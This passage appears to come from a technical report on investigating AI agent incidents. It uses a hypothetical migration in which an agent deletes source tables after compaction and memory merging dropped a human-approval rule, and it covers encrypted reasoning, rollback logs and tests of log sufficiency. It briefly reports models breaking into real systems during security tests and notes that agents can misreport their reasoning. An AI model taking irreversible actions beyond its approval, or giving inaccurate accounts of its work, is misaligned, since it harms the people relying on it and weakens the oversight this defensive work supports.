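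Some tools with similar names are designed to guide later runs instead. *Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentRR, which records how an agent or a person completes a task and condenses the recording into an "experience" for later use. An experience can be an exact series of clicks or a general procedure, and it includes functions that check whether each step is safe. For a future migration, a check could require Keller's confirmation before any deletion. The experience would be of little use in investigating the past migration, because condensing the recording discards the wording of the context, so the company would also need to keep the original recording.

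### Finding the no-deletion rule

Several records could contain the engineer's condition, but most of them leave open whether the model had it when it issued the delete command:

| Record containing the condition | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Engineer's message in the transcript | The agent received the condition in the first session |
| Rule file in the project folder | The company had a rule, which the harness may not have loaded |
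| Hash of the rule file in the third session's log | The harness loaded that version of the file |
| Tool result from reading the plan file | The model received the condition at that step |
| Request that led to the delete command | The harness sent the condition for that call |
| Provider's tokens for the same call | The condition was in the context |

The investigator should start with the request that led to the delete command. If the condition appears there as a user message or in the system prompt, and the response reports no edits, the model almost certainly received it. If it appears only in an old tool result, the investigator has to check whether the server cleared that result before the model read the request. The investigator should search for more than Keller's name, because a summary might have reworded the condition as "wait for sign-off".

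If that request is missing, an earlier one may be enough. For example, a request from the start of the third session might contain the condition. If the log shows that the harness and server only added text after that, the condition must still have been present at the end.

If the condition is absent, the investigator can search the earlier requests to find where it disappeared. Assuming it disappeared once and never came back, they can check the middle request and then keep halving the range that remains. With 200 requests, this takes at most eight checks, so a person can read each of those requests and catch a paraphrase that a text search would miss.

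The condition may have been in the context without anything enforcing it. Anthropic describes Claude Code's main rule files as context rather than enforced configuration, and Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which 84 to 96% of the security rules in such files had no matching control in the harness. The log should also record whether any check outside the model examined the delete command before it ran.

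## Recording memory writes, summaries and rollbacks

The engineer typed the condition about Marta Keller in the first session, and the agent deleted the source tables in the third. The condition could reach the third session only if the agent or the harness saved it as text and later loaded that text, and each rewrite could change it. If the condition is missing from the final request, the investigator needs a record of every rewrite since the engineer typed it.

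### From one session to the next

An agent can save a memory entry with an ordinary file command, or the harness can have a model extract whatever seems worth keeping from the session. Many systems later consolidate the entries, merging them to remove duplicates and keep the store small. At the start of a new session, the harness loads some of the entries into the context. If that context fills up, compaction summarizes them along with everything else, and the agent may then save a new entry based on the summary.

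Suppose the migration agent saved the engineer's condition in the first session. In the second, compaction produced a summary containing the line "remove source tables after verification", and the agent based another entry on it. A merging job ran overnight. The full list of writes might look like this:

| Version | Time | Writer | Old text | New text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session 1 | Agent | None | "Keep source tables until Marta Keller confirms the copy." | Engineer's message |
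| 2 | Session 2, after compaction | Agent | None | "Rows copied. Next: verify, then remove source tables." | Compacted summary |
| 3 | Overnight | Merging job | Both entries | "Rows copied. Remove source tables after verification." | Versions 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Session 3, after the deletion | Agent | Merged entry | "Migration complete. Source tables removed." | Output of the delete command |

The third session began with version 3 and the summary from the second session, and neither mentioned Keller.

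### Restoring the memory as it stood at a given step

The memory file now contains only version 4. An investigator who opened it might conclude that the agent had never stored the condition. A nightly backup would help only if it had run while the condition was still in the file.

The investigator can start from an empty store and apply the listed writes in order up to the step in question. Applying the first three gives the memory available to the third session. Applying only the first two shows that the store contained Keller's name until the merging job ran.

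This works only if the list records every change to the memory and is append-only, meaning that software adds entries but never edits or removes them. An agent with shell access could edit the memory file directly, so the harness should watch the file as well as calls to a memory tool. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the log where the agent cannot modify it. They also have the harness write the records, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

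The harness has to log each recall, including the entry, its version and the inserted text, because a list of writes cannot show whether the third session used version 3.

Replaying thousands of writes can be slow. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by saving a snapshot of the whole memory after every write, alongside the list of writes. Snapshots take much more space. If a store grew steadily to 200 KB over 1,000 writes, the new text would total 200 KB and the snapshots about 100 MB. A company could instead take a snapshot after every hundred writes and replay at most 99 writes to reach any state in between.

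Anthropic's hosted memory store keeps a similar history. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* states that every change to a memory creates a permanent version, and its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that the audit log records which agent and session a memory came from. Customers can also redact old versions, as Anthropic's *Memory Versions* documents. Redaction helps remove personal data, but an investigator could not recover the redacted wording from the history.

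The log should keep every old entry, but the agent's live memory should not. If Keller had confirmed the copy on Monday and withdrawn the confirmation on Tuesday, an agent that could recall both entries might act on Monday's. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in simulated tasks where the correct method changed partway through. Once earlier facts had reversed, agents whose memory kept every entry active succeeded in 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for agents with no memory.

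Their own system labels each entry with its subject. When enough new evidence contradicts an entry, the system moves it to an archive that ordinary recall does not search. With this archiving, the success rate was 95.0%, although the tests used fixed programs instead of a language model and supplied the subject labels. An investigator needs to know when each entry moved to the archive, because an entry can remain in the store after the agent can no longer recall it.

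### What compaction removes

Wang and colleagues, who ran the inbox experiment, also built a larger test suite called ConPACT. It measures how often compaction keeps an instruction that limits how an agent does its task. They wrote 15 such constraints and inserted each one into 50 chat, 50 tool-use and 50 web-research histories, each about 100,000 tokens long. The constraint normally appeared once, in the user's first message. A language model then judged whether the compacted history still contained it.

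On average, compaction kept only 17% of the constraints. Two methods that do not write a summary kept almost none. One keeps the last five turns, and the other deletes less important words. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer histories, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting and the summary instructions.

Retention depended heavily on the length of the history. In the tool-use setting, it reached about 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as they grew. Constraints near the end of the history usually survived more often than those at the start. Marking a constraint as important raised one compactor's retention from 24.4% to 38.3%, so the engineer could have made the condition more likely to survive by stressing it, but could not have relied on that.

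The 17% figure probably overstates the loss in current products, because most of the compactors were open models and Wang and colleagues assembled many of the histories from separate conversations. In the 44 real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, the summaries kept 81% of 269 user constraints, or 75.5% according to a second judge. The 269 constraints include descriptions of what to build, which summaries rarely lose. When Wang and colleagues tested 126 constraints from real software issues, no compactor kept more than 28.6% of them.

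A long run may go through many compactions, and the losses can accumulate. Salle and colleagues tested this with agents that had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. The summary instructions explicitly called for constraints that should persist. Each summary was based on the one before it, so a rule was unlikely to return once omitted.

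The number of rules omitted varied widely by model. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the rise over time may therefore be due to a change in which models wrote the summaries, since the models that compacted most often wrote most of the later ones.

To find the compaction that lost a rule, an investigator needs every summary and the text it replaced. The log should also include the instructions for each summary and the name of the model that wrote it. Finding the compaction this way is possible only if the company can read the summaries, and some providers return compacted context encrypted.

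Salle and colleagues tried saving the full history to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. This did not improve the agents' scores, and one model did worse. The file would still help an investigator, because it preserves the text that the summary replaced.

### Keeping constraints out of the summary

Wang and colleagues propose storing constraints in a separate list. A small language model reads each user message as it arrives and adds any constraint to the list. After compaction, the harness appends the list to the summary. The list contained 90.3% to 95.1% of the constraints, depending on the setting.

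They also tested whether a model followed the constraints by asking it to choose between two answers, one of which broke a constraint. The model chose correctly about 54% of the time with ordinary summaries, which is close to chance, and 93.4 to 96.3% of the time with the list. Chen similarly recommends pinning constraints so that compaction cannot remove them.

In the migration, the list would have preserved the engineer's sentence through the second session and given the investigator a record to compare with each summary. But the extractor reads only user messages, so it would miss a rule that appeared only in a company document. The harness would also need a way to mark the condition as met once Keller had confirmed the copy.

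### What merging removes

Consolidation can preserve a statement but omit who made it. Suppose the agent suggested removing the source tables once the row counts matched, and the engineer never replied. A merged memory might read "Decision: remove source tables once row counts match". In a later session, the agent could easily mistake that for the engineer's decision.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested for this with 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came from a source that could not authorize the later action, such as a tool's output or the assistant's own suggestion. The researchers combined seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most adapted from existing memory systems, with seven language models.

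In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one memory lost the limits that its source had set. The other combination kept none of the unauthorized claims. On average, 17.8% of the unauthorized claims became memories that implied too much authority, 8.2% entered memory with their limits intact, and 74.0% never entered it. So about two-thirds of the claims that entered memory lost their limits.

When the models were required to keep the claim, they lost its limits in 55.8% of cases. Telling them to preserve the source as well reduced this to 9.9%.

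The researchers then gave models a memory without its source, and a task that depended on it. The models took the action in 50.3% of cases where the source did not permit it and 49.4% of cases where it did, so they did not distinguish between the two. Describing the source in words reduced the rate of unauthorized actions to 40.5%, and attaching a separate label that specified what the memory could authorize reduced it to 5.8%.

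In a test of the whole process, one model wrote the memories and another predicted a label for each. The agent took an unauthorized action in 59 of 350 cases without labels and in none with them, and it completed about as many permitted tasks either way. However, labels cannot restore a claim that the memory omitted, and the agent completed only 40% of the permitted tasks.

A memory log should therefore store the label with the source passage. In the migration, a label such as "agent's suggestion, not approved" would have warned the agent in the third session, and the investigator could check the label against the original message.

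### Eight places to record a transfer

Memory writes and summaries are two of the ways that information moves around an agent. Shah and Kathrotia divide an agent's state into four stores: the working context, the session history, the persistent memory, and the environment, which includes files, databases and web pages. They identify eight kinds of transfer and specify what the harness should record at each one:

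| Transfer | What happens | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Tool output or a page enters the context | Source, hash, trust and sensitivity labels, and the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly | The harness loads rule files, tool descriptions and memories | Hash of each item, which memories it admitted, and which rules have an enforcing control |
| Compaction | A summary replaces older turns | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped, with a hash and location for the full transcript |
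| Memory write | Content enters the memory store | Source passages, authority label, result of any verification, and writer |
| Consolidation | Memory entries merge | Source passages, authority label, whether the entry is still valid, and entries replaced or revoked |
| Action | The agent changes the environment | Tool, arguments, sources of the input, approval and number of times used, and time |
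| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Snapshots of the environment, transcript and memory, the server's cache and session, and effects already committed |
| Delegation | The agent passes work to another agent | Task, sources, permissions passed on, and result returned |

All eight use a common format, which includes the session, the step, the time, and the hash of the previous record. Changing or removing an earlier record breaks this chain of hashes. The chain does not protect against an operator who can rewrite the entire store.

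An investigator can follow these records backward from the delete command. Its action record would point to the context, and the context-assembly record would list version 3 of the memory. The consolidation record would identify the two entries that version 3 replaced, one of which contained Keller's name. The compaction record would show why the summary also lacked the name. The rule was lost in two places, so repairing only the merging job would leave the other fault uncorrected.

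In Shah and Kathrotia's 240 test runs, the harmless half included legitimate approvals, compactions and rollbacks. The faulty half covered six kinds of fault, with 20 runs of each:

- injected instructions with a false source
- constraints lost in compaction
- memories that gained authority when merged
- approvals reused after a rollback
- rollbacks that left the server's cache in place
- sub-agents that broke limits on permissions or untrusted data

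They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with spans from OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for tracing software. A span is a timed record of one operation, such as a model call.

| Records available | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool-call log | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, without model-based checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
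| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Full records without source links | Not reported | Not reported | 48.3% |
| Full records without approval and cache data | Not reported | Not reported | 65.0% |
| Full records without changes made by rewrites | Not reported | Not reported | 83.3% |

The spans produced many false alarms because they contained no lasting record of approvals, so permitted actions looked suspicious. The simpler transfer checks missed only 10 of the 120 faults. In all 10, a summary had lost a constraint but kept every name and identifier that software could match. A model that compared the constraints with the summary caught eight of them. In the migration, software could easily detect the loss of "Marta Keller" by matching names, but detecting a change from "confirms the copy is good" to "has seen the copy" would require a model.

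Creating the records took very little time. Over 20,000 operations, the median delay was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for seven of the transfers and 81.6 microseconds for compaction, where the software compares identifiers before and after. The average record was 524 bytes. These figures exclude the model-based checks and the storage of full text, which would add much more overhead.

Because Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, the 98.3% applies only to those six kinds of fault. They acknowledge that the system still needs testing on live agents and that nobody has measured how well the constraint check works on real failures.

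### Recording a rollback

After discovering the deletion, the company might sensibly restore the tables from a backup and return the agent's memory to version 2. But this could destroy evidence of what the agent had in memory when it deleted the tables.

Su and colleagues' ChronoMem, for example, removes all later versions when it restores an earlier one. An investigator could presumably rebuild the removed versions from its append-only list of events. A safer approach is to log the rollback as a new event and keep everything before it. The migration's list would then gain a fifth version with the same contents as version 2.

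The word "rollback" in a log can refer to different operations, several of which Su and colleagues compare. Google's Agent Development Kit can rewind a session, but this does not restore data shared across a user's sessions or anything in outside systems. OpenAI's Agents SDK can remove recent items from a conversation's history. Google's cloud service can return a single memory to an earlier revision, while ChronoMem restores the whole memory. None of these would bring back the deleted tables. A rollback record should therefore list what the harness restored and what it left unchanged, including the server's cache. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, that cache kept influencing decisions after the transcript was clean.

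The record also needs to identify the exact version restored. ChronoMem lets a user ask in ordinary language to undo something, then searches for the version that fits. On one set of long conversations, its first choice was correct in only 20.5% of cases. If the log contained only the request, such as "go back to before the merge", an investigator could not reliably tell which version was restored.

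Restoring an agent's memory works better than telling it to ignore what came later. Su and colleagues tested both by asking questions about an earlier point in a conversation. With Llama 3.1-8B, the answers scored 2.3% for overlap with the correct ones with only the instruction and 36.1% with the memory restored. A rerun of the migration's third session should give the agent version 3 of the store, without the later entry about the completed deletion.

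Few systems support rollback well. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting state and found that research concentrates on storing and retrieving information, and that rollback was the rarest capability.

### Springdrift, a working design

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent system that keeps most of these records. It has ten append-only stores for different kinds of memory, including facts, tasks, past cases and email. The software calculates the agent's current memory by replaying the stores' entries in order. A separate log records every model call, tool call and delegation, and links each to the request that led to it.

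The folder containing the stores, settings and logs is also a repository in Git, a tool that programmers use to keep every version of their code. By default, Springdrift saves a version every five minutes, so an investigator can restore an earlier version or list what changed between two versions. A memory that the agent added and replaced within the same five minutes might not appear as current in any saved version, but both writes would remain in the append-only stores.

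Brady ran one copy of the system over 23 days, and it was active on 19 of them. It made 3,797 tool calls and produced 41.3 MB of records. At that rate, a year of daily use would produce about 800 MB. In one demonstration, Brady used only the logs to reconstruct a 56-second episode with six model calls and five tool calls. These results come from one operator using one agent, and Brady has not tested how the storage performs over longer periods.

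Springdrift also illustrates how a complete write log can leave the contents of the context uncertain. The system reduces its confidence in a fact as the fact ages:

cₜ = c₀ × 2^(−t/h)

where c₀ is the original confidence, t is the fact's age in days, and h is 30 by default. A fact stored with a confidence of 0.8 falls to 0.4 after 30 days and 0.2 after 60, although nobody has written anything new. The calculation happens when the agent reads the fact, so an investigator needs the time of the recall as well as the stored value.

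Two other settings affect what the agent can recall. By default, the system loads up to 30 days of entries at startup into the index that its memory tools search, and it limits the memory section of the prompt to 8,000 characters, cutting lower-priority material first. If the engineer had typed the condition 40 days before the deletion, it would still be in the files, but the agent's usual searches probably would not have found it. The fields Brady lists for each logged step include the model, the number of tokens and the output, but not the assembled prompt. To establish what the model received, the company would have to save that prompt too, or rebuild it from the stores with the same code, settings and clock time.

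## Reasoning and summaries that only the provider can read

Suppose the migration agent wrote 3,000 tokens of reasoning before the delete command. That reasoning might include a line such as "Keller hasn't replied, but the row counts match", or it might not mention Keller at all. The company saved every response, so it probably has those tokens, but only in encrypted form, which it can't read. The compacted summary that carried the task between sessions may be encrypted too.

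### What the customer receives

Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning in "thinking blocks", each with a text field and a signature field. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the signature contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, while the text field contains at most a summary. On Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and all Claude 5 models, the text field is empty unless the developer asks for a summary. No setting returns the original text. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* listed Claude Sonnet 3.7 as still returning its full reasoning, while the newer Claude 4 models returned summaries.

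A separate model writes the summary, and the model doing the task never receives it. In the migration, the summary might read "Row counts match, so I'll clean up the source tables" whether or not the reasoning had mentioned Keller. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning, so the company can estimate its length from the bill. If the company paid for 3,020 output tokens and can see a 20-token command, the model wrote about 3,000 tokens of reasoning.

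Anthropic sometimes encrypts part of the reasoning for safety reasons and returns it in a separate type of block with no readable text. A harness that saves only ordinary thinking blocks will lose the encrypted ones without warning.

Several recent Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent. The customer can choose to see a summary of each update. When the harness sends the block back, the model receives the full update, so even the summary the customer can read differs from the text in the model's context.

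OpenAI never returns raw reasoning either. It provides a summary if the developer asks for one, and reports the exact number of reasoning tokens. If the customer has chosen not to store responses with OpenAI, each reasoning item includes an encrypted copy of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, an older guide from June 2026, told developers to request this copy in every call, so a company that didn't may have no encrypted copy.

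A company that lets OpenAI store its responses may not have the encrypted copy. In the July 2025 forum thread *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a user reported that OpenAI rejected requests for that copy and that they therefore could not resume conversations after the default 30-day storage period. OpenAI may have changed this since.

### Whether the model receives it again

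After a tool call, the harness has to send the thinking blocks back unchanged with the tool's result. Anthropic's server decrypts each signature and puts the original reasoning into the context. If Anthropic returns a block with an empty text field, the server ignores anything the developer writes in that field.

Sending reasoning back doesn't guarantee that the model receives it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps its earlier reasoning only until the next user message, while Sonnet 4.6 keeps it for the whole conversation. If the engineer had typed "continue" halfway through the third session, Sonnet 4.5 would have lost all its reasoning up to that point and Sonnet 4.6 would have kept it, even if the harness had sent both models the same history. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 also omit reasoning from earlier turns by default.

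OpenAI states in each response whether the model could use reasoning from earlier turns. Responses from both companies also have a field called input_transformations that lists reasoning their servers removed. A company running an agent should save this field for every call, because the stored conversation looks the same whether or not reasoning was removed.

Harnesses also remove reasoning. OpenClaw, the agent from the inbox incident, strips reasoning from earlier turns before sending the history to some servers. But for services that sign their output, it preserves even blank messages byte for byte so that later reasoning remains valid.

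The best-documented accidental loss happened in Claude Code between March 26 and April 10, 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company meant to clear old reasoning once when a user resumed a session left idle for more than an hour, but a bug repeated the clearing on every later turn. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had chosen its actions, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

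Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most of the company's tests. Each faulty request contained an instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning, so the problem would have been visible in a saved copy of the full request but not in a transcript of the messages and tool calls.

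OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* warns of similar effects when a model loses its reasoning items. The model's answers can get worse, and it may use tokens repeating earlier work. In the migration, an agent that had decided in its reasoning to wait for Keller could lose that decision without any change in the visible conversation.

### Encrypted compaction

Harnesses usually write summaries that a person can read, but some providers now offer compaction as a service and encrypt the result. When the context reaches a length the developer has set, OpenAI's server compacts it and returns an encrypted item. OpenAI says the item carries "key prior state and reasoning" into later calls and is not intended for people to read. The developer can then drop everything before it.

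If the migration's harness had done this, the engineer's condition could have reached the delete step only through the encrypted item. The company would have held the record that carried the objective but could not have searched it for Keller's name. It also could not have checked which instructions had survived, which Salle and colleagues were able to do because their summaries were readable.

OpenAI's separate compaction call leaves more text readable. OpenAI's *Compact conversation* describes the call's output as all the user messages followed by one encrypted item. The engineer typed the condition as a user message, so it would survive word for word. A rule the agent had read in a plan file would have entered the context as a tool result, so after compaction it could survive only inside the encrypted item.

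If a developer adds a tool partway through a conversation, OpenAI's automatic compaction also stores the tool's definition in the encrypted item. An investigator reading the third session's requests could then find the agent calling a tool that none of those requests define.

Developers have little control over what the compaction item preserves. OpenAI has deprecated custom instructions for compaction, and from GPT-6.2 onward, its server can drop later reasoning when a developer uses an item created with those instructions. A company that used custom instructions to keep every prohibition might therefore lose some of the agent's reasoning.

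xAI's *Context Compaction* describes a similar service for its Grok models. A single encrypted item replaces the whole conversation, including the system prompts, attached files and earlier reasoning, and leaves out lengthy tool output. In xAI's sample response, 45 messages with a total of 12,000 tokens become a record that took 800 tokens to write. The customer sees these counts but none of the text.

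xAI tells developers that they can safely discard the original messages. That is true for continuing the conversation, but a company that might have to investigate it should keep both the messages and the item. The messages show what the compactor received. To get some idea of what it kept, the company could continue from the item many times and count how often the agent waits for Keller.

### Reasoning tied to its original context

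Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a 2026 notice to customers, announced that the company's server would check the history before each thinking block. If the developer has changed the system prompt, the tools or any earlier message since Claude wrote the block, the request fails. Developers can instead have the server drop the affected blocks and continue. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

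Anthropic's developer guide, also called *Preserved thinking*, explains that a block is tied to a model and sometimes to an account as well. OpenAI has comparable rules:

| Change since the model wrote the reasoning | Anthropic, on models with the check | OpenAI, from GPT-6.2 onward |
|---|---|---|
| Developer edits earlier text | Returns an error, or drops the reasoning if the developer has chosen that | Drops the reasoning |
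| Request goes to a different model | Drops the reasoning if the new model can't read it | Drops it if the model is from another family or less capable |
| Request comes from a different account | Drops reasoning from four of the models, unless the accounts are linked | Drops it if the organization differs |
| Request carries a different end-user identifier | Has no such condition | Drops the reasoning |

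These rules make it easy to spoil an attempt to resume from the step before the delete command. If the company replaced a password in its log with a placeholder, the history no longer matches. The same happens if the harness inserts the current date into the system prompt and the investigator tries again the next day. If the company gives the log to an outside expert, the expert's account may be unable to use the reasoning, in which case Anthropic's server will drop it without returning an error. Unless the expert checks input_transformations, they might not notice that the agent has lost its reasoning.

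The rules also interfere with experiments that change one input. Suppose the investigator wants to know whether the agent would have waited if the summary had mentioned Keller. Adding Keller's name to the summary invalidates all the reasoning that came after it. The server can drop that reasoning and continue, but then the experiment has changed two things, and either could explain a different outcome.

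One remedy is to run a control with a meaningless edit at the same place, such as an extra space, so that the server drops the same blocks. Comparing the two sets of runs isolates the effect of Keller's name, but only for an agent without its earlier reasoning. To keep all the reasoning, the investigator can instead change material that came after the last thinking block, such as the final row count. The investigator can also add a reminder at the end of the conversation, but this tests whether a late reminder would have helped, not whether the faulty summary caused the deletion.

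OpenAI permits one more kind of experiment, because deleting a whole item does not by itself make its server drop later reasoning. The investigator could remove the saved note from the third session and run the final step again. But the note's content would still be in the context if the model had repeated it in its reasoning.

Anthropic advises developers who delete a password or an injected instruction from the history to also delete every thinking block after its first appearance. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, rejected text remained in a leftover cache. It could also remain in encrypted reasoning, where a text search of the company's log would not find it.

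### Storing, continuing, reading and recomputing

A company may be able to do some of these things with an encrypted item but not others:

| Ability | Customer of a hosted model | Provider | Company running an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the item | Yes, if the provider returns it and the harness saves it | Yes, if it retains the response | Yes, as ordinary tokens |
| Continue from it | Only through the provider, under the conditions above | Yes | Yes |
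| Read it | No, apart from any summary | Yes, with the item and the key | Yes |
| Recompute the model's state from it | No | Yes, with the key, the weights and the rest of the context | Yes |

Under zero data retention, the customer may have the only copy of the encrypted reasoning while the provider has the only key, so neither can read it alone. If the customer deletes its log, nobody can recover the reasoning.

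The provider could also destroy or lose the key, and then nobody could read the item unless somebody had kept a readable copy. In their guides to reasoning, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to promise to keep its keys for any particular length of time. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its public models, but the weights can't decrypt anything.

Even a temporary fault can leave items that fail on some platforms after it is fixed. On January 23, 2026, Anthropic's servers began rejecting valid signatures when customers moved conversations between cloud platforms. Anthropic reported in *Elevated errors* (2026) that it fixed the fault within hours, but warned that responses received during an eight-hour window might still fail on a different platform.

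After a provider retires a model, another model may still accept its reasoning. All current Claude models can read reasoning blocks from Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic retired on November 30. If the migration had run on Sonnet 4.5, the company could continue it on a newer model with the original reasoning in context, although the result would be weak evidence of what Sonnet 4.5 would have done. Only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read blocks that either of them produced. OpenAI's reasoning items work only within one model family, so customers can't use them after OpenAI shuts down the last model in that family.

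Losing the account can have the same effect. When one account sends reasoning that came from another, Anthropic may ignore it if the original account is no longer in good standing. If Anthropic suspended the company's account because of what the agent had done, the company might be unable to continue the run from any account. Anthropic could presumably still read the reasoning blocks if the company sent them.

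### Why providers hide reasoning

Anthropic says it returns summaries to prevent misuse. Its notice about the new check focuses on distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic reports that distillers work on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts, and that the resulting models can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Distillation is also a commercial concern because the resulting models may compete with Claude.

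The notice also gives privacy as a reason. Reasoning can contain private information that appears nowhere else in the transcript, so a leaked transcript is less harmful if only the original account can use the reasoning.

Another argument for hiding the reasoning is that it contains unvetted content. A provider may want the model to reason freely, partly so that its own staff can look for signs of bad intentions. Training the model to make its reasoning presentable might teach it to leave those signs out. Without that training, however, the reasoning may contain dangerous details or offensive remarks that the provider would not allow in an answer.

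These are good reasons for not publishing all reasoning by default, but they are weaker when a customer wants to read the reasoning behind one deletion. Three thousand tokens about a database migration would be little help in training a competing model, and most of the private information in them probably came from the customer's own records. The provider could remove anything dangerous before disclosing the rest, as long as it marked each removal.

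The investigator, however, has no good substitute for the full reasoning. A summary may omit the sentence that matters. Asking the model to explain itself produces new text, not the original reasoning, and Anthropic's newer models may refuse requests to repeat their internal reasoning. The full reasoning would show whether the model had mentioned the condition and, if so, how it had interpreted it. It would not prove what caused the deletion, because a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced the model.

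### Ways to give investigators access

The simplest option is for the provider to decrypt blocks on request. The customer would send the encrypted blocks from the relevant steps and prove that it owned the account. This needs no new storage, and limiting each request to a few steps would make it unattractive to anyone trying to distill the model. Decrypting the blocks would also let the provider recompute the model's state, if the provider still has the weights.

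The main weakness is that the provider has an interest in the outcome. If the reasoning showed that Claude had understood the engineer's condition and ignored it, Anthropic would be disclosing evidence against its own product. The investigator could compare the length of the disclosed text with the number of tokens billed, but that would not detect a changed sentence. The provider could make a stronger check possible by including a hash of the reasoning in every response. If it also mixed a random value into the hash and revealed that value only with the text, nobody could test guesses about the reasoning against the hash until then.

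With escrow, an independent organization would hold the decryption keys and release them under agreed conditions, such as a court order or a serious incident. The customer would keep the encrypted items, so the escrow organization could not read anything alone. Some providers already divide custody of customer data in other ways. OpenAI's *Your data* describes a form of zero data retention in which OpenAI runs automated safety monitoring and the customer must set up storage that it controls.

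Escrow would still work if the provider refused to cooperate or went out of business. The organization would need a separate key for each customer, or preferably each session, so that releasing one did not expose everyone else's reasoning. It would also be an obvious target for theft. The keys would make the reasoning readable, but recomputing the model's state would still require the provider's weights.

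Developers who use an open model don't need permission to read its reasoning. Fireworks AI, which hosts such models, returns their reasoning as readable text and requires developers to send it back when an agent reasons between tool calls. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also keep the exact tokens and recompute the state. But it may have to accept a less capable model, and it is responsible for protecting any private information in the reasoning.

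Open models can lose reasoning too. A bot-written answer in the vLLM forum thread *can we preserve reasoning state across turns for multi-turn conversations for gpt-oss* mentions a bug, since fixed, in how vLLM handled earlier reasoning from OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. But a company running vLLM can find such a fault without the developer's help by comparing the tokens the model wrote with the tokens it received next.

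For a company that depends on a hosted model, the most realistic choice is probably to have the provider agree to disclosure in the contract, before anything goes wrong. The contract should cover how long the provider will keep the keys, whether it will decrypt items after a model is retired or an account is closed, and who may check the result. Without those terms, the company could preserve all the encrypted items from the migration and still have no right to learn what they contained.

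## Testing whether a log is sufficient and which state carried the objective

Suppose the company has now collected everything it can about the migration: the requests, the tool results, the memory writes and, with the provider's help, the hidden reasoning. The investigator should test this log before drawing conclusions from it, because nothing in the log will show that an item is missing. If the log passes, the investigator can restore the agent's state just before the deletion, change one part of it, and see whether the agent still deletes the tables.

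### Three tests of a log

| Test | What passing shows | What the log could still lack | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playback finishes with every request matching | The log explains everything the harness sent | Anything the provider added, removed or kept on its server | The harness code and the log |
| Recomputation finds the recorded tokens about as likely as expected | The tokens are typical of these weights in this context | A short passage that affected only a few tokens | The weights, exact tokens and sampling settings |
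| Continuations from the restored step often repeat the action | The restored state can produce the original behavior | Other state that also made the action likely | The same model, and tools that are safe to run |

The playback tool has to compare each request with the recorded one. If it only returned the next saved response, it would reach the end even if the harness had read the wrong version of the memory file.

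For recomputation, "high probability" needs a more exact meaning, because random sampling regularly picks unlikely tokens. The surprise of a recorded token is −ln pₜ, where pₜ is the probability that the recomputation gives it under the original sampling settings. The average surprise that sampling should produce at that step is the entropy, Hₜ. The investigator adds up the differences:

D = Σₜ (−ln pₜ − Hₜ)

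If the log is right, D should be close to zero. In the earlier choice, the message to Keller had a probability of 0.6 and the delete command 0.4. The command's surprise is 0.92 and the entropy is 0.67, so picking the command was unremarkable. Over 3,000 reasoning tokens, random variation might give D a standard deviation of about 55. A value of 30 would be ordinary, but 400 would mean that the weights, the settings or the context were wrong.

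This test can easily miss a small omission. Suppose the log lacked a sentence that had raised the probability of one decisive token from 0.40 to 0.95. The omission would change that token's surprise by only 0.87, which is far too little to notice in the total. The investigator can measure the test's sensitivity by deleting a known sentence from a copy of the log and recomputing D. If D barely changes, a passing score is no evidence that the log contains every sentence of that kind.

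The continuation test has only one original outcome to compare with. If the agent deletes the tables in 72 of 100 continuations, the original deletion was a likely outcome. If it deletes them in none of 200, the true rate is probably below 1.5%, so either the original run was a rare event or the log is missing something that influenced the deletion.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during misconfigured security tests. In one, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realized the target was real. When the researchers resampled from points in that transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so they concluded the original restraint may have been luck.

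### Removing one item and sampling again

A log that passes these tests still doesn't identify which item led to the deletion. The transfer records that Shah and Kathrotia propose can show the step where a rule disappeared, but not whether the agent would have obeyed it.

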